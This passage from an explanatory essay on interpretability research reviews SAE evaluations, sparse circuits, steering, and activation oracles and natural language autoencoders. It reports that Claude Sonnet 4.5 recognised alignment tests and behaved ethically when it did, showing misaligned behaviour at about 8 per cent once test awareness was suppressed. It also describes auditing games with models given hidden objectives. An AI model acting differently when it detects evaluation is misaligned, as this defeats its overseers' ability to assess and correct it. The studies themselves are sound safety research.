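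Bushnaq and colleagues found that some of their pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along v or in the opposite direction. The Russian and English neuron had the same problem. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that calling the pieces a network's true mechanisms assumes that real networks have such mechanisms. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that looks only for the pieces that matter on chosen data, which takes much less computing power.

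### Networks trained to be readable

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the network instead of the tool used to study it. They trained transformers on Python code and gradually forced more of the weights to zero, which left each neuron with only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as many nodes as they could while preserving the model's performance. The resulting circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

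One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One early neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. In this network, individual neurons and weights are good units of explanation.

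Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. In a text of ten tokens, two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But in a text of 20 tokens, two brackets give an average of 0.1, which is below the threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. An explanation that predicts a surprising failure is better supported than one that only reproduces the behaviour it came from.

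The team chose the three circuits it studied closely because they seemed simple, so these were among the easiest cases. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also served other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. It also notes that the same weight can take part in many circuits.

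In the sparse models themselves, this method builds a unit rather than discovering one. Neurons there have few connections because the training procedure removed the rest. The circuits in these models are no less real for that, but the clarity of their neurons is not evidence that neurons in other networks are equally clear.

We can learn about ordinary networks from this method only if they use similar circuits. There is some evidence that they do. Similarly capable ordinary models also failed on long nested lists, although other ways of counting brackets might fail there too. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the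 other mark. A second, similar experiment had a weaker effect.

However, the training rewarded the sparse model for matching the ordinary one. Gao and colleagues also note that each bridge amounts to an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations. So any conclusion about the ordinary model depends on a learned translation that may fail in the ways SAEs do.

The other option is to use readable networks in place of ordinary ones. These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. But developers may be making ordinary networks more readable without intending to. Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons may work well as units partly because of newer designs, such as MLPs that multiply two signals together and models that send each input to only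 a few of many separate MLPs. If they are right, the return to neurons is due partly to changes in the networks and partly to better measurements, and a later design could reverse it.

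## How well the units work in practice

Researchers can also judge a unit by what it lets them do. This is a separate kind of evidence from whether the unit is fundamental. The population vector, for example, is useful without being fundamental. The transistors of the 6502 microprocessor are fundamental, since they produce Donkey Kong, but a list of them is little help to someone who wants to change the game's rules.

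For most tasks, researchers can use simpler tools instead of SAE latents. If latents are close to the network's own concepts, they should outperform those tools in some cases, such as when a researcher has few examples of what they are looking for.

### Detecting and steering known concepts

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for that advantage in 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline ran on the front page. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B and ready-made SAEs. For each task, they picked the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average activity differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a linear classifier on them. They compared this with classifiers that used the raw activations.

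They measured classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a random "yes" example gets a higher score than a random "no" example. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1. They then imagined a researcher who tries several methods on each task and keeps whichever does best on a validation set. With plenty of balanced data, a researcher who could also use SAE classifiers chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding that option slightly lowered average performance on new examples. The SAEs also didn't help when data were scarce or unbalanced, or when some labels were wrong.

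They also did worse when the test examples differed from the training examples. One latent, labelled "mentions of living rooms", had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it did not activate on the French phrase. Its label fitted the English text, but the latent responded to the English phrase more than to the concept of a living room.

An earlier study at Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE classifiers that used each latent's highest activity in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, the SAE classifiers won 19.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent when they used only the last token. But when the rival classifiers could also combine information from the whole text, the SAE classifiers' win rate fell to 8.7 per cent.

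Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for both detecting concepts and steering with them. One of the simplest methods is difference in means:

v = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

Researchers can then use v for detection or steering, like any other direction. In detection, this method had an average AUROC of 0.942, about the same as a linear probe's 0.940. SAE latents chosen by their automatic labels had only 0.695, but latents chosen with the help of labelled examples had 0.917. That closes about nine-tenths of the gap to the other two methods, so the SAE usually did contain a suitable latent, but the labels were a poor guide to which one it was.

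For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero. Steering with SAE latents scored 0.165 on average, and steering with difference in means scored 0.239. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

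*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts this. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled latents by matching their activity to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned the steering strength for each latent separately. On several of the forums, steering then worked about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only small matrices added to the model's own. It still did worse than prompting. They kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags, so the result applies to good latents, not typical ones. Random latents with their old labels did about as badly as in *AxBench*. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe steering as "controlled damage", a drawback that makes it less attractive in a product than in an experiment.

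### What a failed comparison can show

In a similar test in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and checked whether the classifiers still worked on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Classifiers based on SAEs did worse than linear probes, and partly for that reason the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

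Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that such tests provide little evidence about whether latents are the right units. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into meaningful concepts, a classifier built on a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiments tested a different hypothesis, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. The disadvantage of SAE-based classifiers is also partly inherent, since a probe on the raw activation can use information that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

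Another participant in the discussion with Marks pointed out that the network's concept may differ from the experimenter's. Suppose a model's concept of harm closely but imperfectly matches the dataset's definition. A probe trained on the dataset learns the dataset's definition, so a latent that captures the model's concept would score worse than the probe, even though it better predicts what the model will do. A fairer test would be to have people predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it is about to refuse.

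A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision didn't rest on one experiment. Latents had disappointed on several tasks, problems such as absorption had emerged, and most of the successes seemed narrow. He would have accepted a small deficit, but thought a large one suggested either that harmful intent is not one of the model's concepts or that the SAE had failed to find it. These explanations have opposite implications for the unit, and the classification score doesn't show which is correct.

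In December 2025 the team announced in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing the complete reverse-engineering of networks. It would instead choose measurable tasks connected to a safety goal and try simple methods first. The team regretted spending much of 2024 judging SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity, because nobody knew what a somewhat lower error would make possible. Its leader, Neel Nanda, had already told 80,000 Hours that he was "a big convert to probes".

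One reader of *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by forecasting its uses. The objection is somewhat persuasive for units, since a correct but immature unit may perform worse than a convenient tool that researchers have refined for years. But supporters of any unit that fails could make the same defence, even if the unit is wrong. The defence is persuasive only if they say which results would make them give up the unit.

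### Searching without labels

A probe needs labelled examples of a known concept, whereas an SAE can reveal something nobody had thought to label. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect ungrammatical text but often disagreed with a standard dataset of grammatical judgements. Many of the dataset's labels turned out to be doubtful, as a panel of three language models disagreed with 25 per cent of a sample of them. Where the panel and the dataset disagreed, the single latent matched the panel more often than a linear classifier did.

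In another dataset, which mixed human-written and machine-written text, one of the most informative latents was for punctuation. The machine-written passages were more likely to end with a full stop, so a classifier could tell the two apart without learning anything about style. But in both cases, the researchers could have found the problem by examining an ordinary linear classifier. They found it through the latents first partly because the latents already had labels.

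Researchers can also use latents to remove a false association from a model without data in which the two things associated appear separately. Marks and colleagues did this by hand for a classifier that guessed professions partly from gender. SAEBench scores the same kind of edit. Marks later acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text also works well. He concluded that the example was easier than he had thought, but he still expects the approach to matter where no such shortcut exists.

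Auditing games are a more demanding test. Researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden objective or a secret, and auditors try to discover it. SAEs have helped auditors in these games, although in one of them searching the training data by meaning also worked. A contest on classification tasks can miss structure that a different use of the latents would reveal. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the general problem with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

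### Examining Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-documented use of an internal unit on a released model involved a direction found for the purpose. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* describes how Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025:

1. The company ran its existing alignment tests, and the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent.
2. Researchers found that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it did.
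3. A team led by Jack Lindsey obtained a direction associated with awareness of being tested and subtracted it from the model's activations while the model ran.
4. When the tests were repeated with this change, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8 per cent.

Subtracting any large vector can disturb a model, so the inference depends on comparing this direction with unrelated ones of the same size. The intervention also only partly suppressed the model's awareness, so the 8 per cent is an imperfect estimate of how the model behaves when it treats a situation as real.

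The investigation still answered a question that the tests alone could not. It required only one direction with a reliable effect, whether or not the rest of the layer consists of directions too. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the episode, Nanda (2025) stressed that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

Developers have since added methods that describe activations in words. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that Anthropic used one of them in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, again to check whether the model was aware of being tested without saying so. Developers publish such examinations in documents called system cards. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) discusses several examples, including the cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026). Developers used the tools to investigate,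 among other things, whether a model was reasoning about its grader and whether it had unexpressed negative emotions. They mostly hedge the answers in the cards, because nobody has an independent way to check them.

### Models that describe activations

Two of these methods don't use a fixed dictionary. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about an activation inserted into its first layer. For example, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether the model believes it is in "evaluation or deployment", then repeats the question with the options reversed. If the oracle favours whichever option comes last by 1 logit, "evaluation" might lead by 0.5 in the first order and by 2.5 in the second. Averaging the two leads gives 1.5 and removes the bias.

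The other method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), consists of two language models. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a short text, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Researchers train both to make the result point in the same direction as the original:

maximise cos(reconstructor(verbaliser(h)), h)

An NLA therefore resembles an SAE, but it describes an activation with a paragraph of text instead of a list of active latents. *From Correlation to Cause* reports that in large models the text preserves 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations. It also reports that the text contains false statements about the input, and that further training does not make them less frequent.

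The objective makes this possible. Suppose the input is a recipe and the verbaliser writes that it comes from Lyon, which the recipe never mentions. The mistake won't lower the reconstruction score if the reconstructor ignores place names in recipes, and it may even raise the score if French recipes produce similar activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that users of NLAs still rely mainly on the reconstruction score, even though the inventors of NLAs warned that nothing in the objective forces explanations to be faithful. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) instead evaluates explanations on tasks such as predicting how a text continues and how the model will respond.

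Oracles have a different weakness. They may recover the input text from the activation and answer from that text, in which case they reveal nothing beyond what is in the transcript. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) therefore recommends tests that are hard for a monitor that sees only text. On one test, an oracle given activations from about 20 tokens matched such a monitor, but with 50 tokens it did better.

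Both methods look most promising when the activation contains something the text does not. In one kind of auditing game, a model has learned a secret word it must not reveal. A successful strategy is to list the concepts active just before the model replies and pick out any that appear nowhere in the conversation. *AuditBench* (2026) gives auditing agents an oracle's descriptions of a suspect model's activations on 50 prompts, with five answers for each position. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies NLAs to the difference between a model's activations and those of each fine-tuned version, so whatever the two share mostly cancels out.

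That paper samples four explanations for each activation difference and counts how often they contain a target word. If each explanation had an independent 30 per cent chance of mentioning the target, an auditor who read all four would see it 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). But the auditor would also see more false leads, and in a real audit would have no target word to help tell which explanations were correct.

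### Predicting behaviour from explanations

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether SAEs, oracles and NLAs help with ordinary behaviour that nobody has planted. They had a language model search real conversations for surprising responses and then edit the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining this calculation:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

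Here "random" is a fraction from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. With max = 10 and min = 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. The range was wrong in 26 of Gemma's 30 responses. After the experimenters renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it was wrong in only one of 30, so the misleading names had evidently caused most of the errors.

From many such experiments, the researchers built 1,294 claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour of Gemma's. They called a claim true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and false if it had changed it by at most 15. A second language model, the predictor, read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could also consult one of the three tools up to five times, but it could not run the edit or steer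 Gemma, since that would come close to looking up the answer. These are the AUROC scores for three different predictors:

| Available to the predictor | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE latents | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

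None of the tools helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The overall result was the same with a second target model, Qwen3 8B. Varying the number of consultations also made no difference.

The tools sometimes revealed something useful. Gemma wrongly described a piece of code as a trick to "prevent compiler optimizations", and the NLA's descriptions suggested that it had memorised this association rather than inferred it from the surrounding text. The predictor then changed its answer to the correct one. In another case, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the settings of an unrelated tool, but the NLA described it as listing famous streamers, which misled the predictor.

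Such gains and losses roughly cancelled out. NLAs mostly made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. This raised its accuracy from 74 to 81 per cent when the edit had no effect, and lowered it from 73 to 63 per cent when the edit had one.

Of the three tools, only the SAE has a fixed dictionary, and this made no visible difference. The outputs almost always described both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but they didn't connect the two. When the researchers checked the NLA's outputs for 479 true claims, they found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only three. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this causal relation may be recoverable only from weights or circuits, or that it is present in activations and the tools fail to bring it out. In the first case, a better list of features would not help much.

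The test is a limited measure of interpretability. Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could reach without running the edits, and the test used behaviours whose causes show up in the prompt. In the secret-word game, by contrast, the foreign concept stands out against the conversation. The result is therefore compatible with the successes in auditing games, but it gives little reason to trust the same tools to explain why a released model behaved as it did.

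NLAs might still be useful for generating ideas, but frontier models can evidently suggest plausible causes easily without them. Karvonen and colleagues took four behaviours that the inventors of NLAs had explained with their tool and described only the behaviours to two older language models. For every behaviour, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. One behaviour was answering an English prompt in Russian, which came from training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Choosing between plausible causes is therefore a more valuable job for a tool than suggesting them.

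### Where the unit has gone

An explainer takes a whole activation as input, so in one sense it completes the move to populations that SAEs made only halfway. It doesn't require concepts to be single directions. In principle, it could describe a point on the weekday circle as "Thursday" without a separate latent for each day.

But the researcher still has to choose which layer and positions to read. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), oracles guessed secret words from activations. With the same model and oracle, accuracy was 41 per cent for activations taken three-quarters of the way through the network and 6 per cent for those taken halfway. The verbaliser also has to answer in words, which brings back something like Barlow's proposal that each active neuron stands for a pattern about as complex as a word. If a network uses a concept that no short phrase expresses,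 the verbaliser has to approximate it or leave it out.

The explainer must also divide up the activation to describe it. It does so with its own neurons and directions, which need explaining as much as those of the model it describes. An oracle could work well because it has learned the right parts, or because it has learned correlations between activations and topics that involve no particular parts. Good answers are therefore weak evidence about the unit, as is a probe's accuracy.

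Failures are also harder to locate with an explainer than with an SAE. A researcher using an SAE can compare dictionaries, inspect individual latents and measure the reconstruction error. An explainer has no list of latents to inspect, and if it does not mention a subject, the activation may contain nothing relevant or the explainer may be unable to read it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for specific concepts. Someone auditing a model for deception would need to know that the oracle had no blind spot for deception, and could find out only by testing it on activations from a model already known to deceive.
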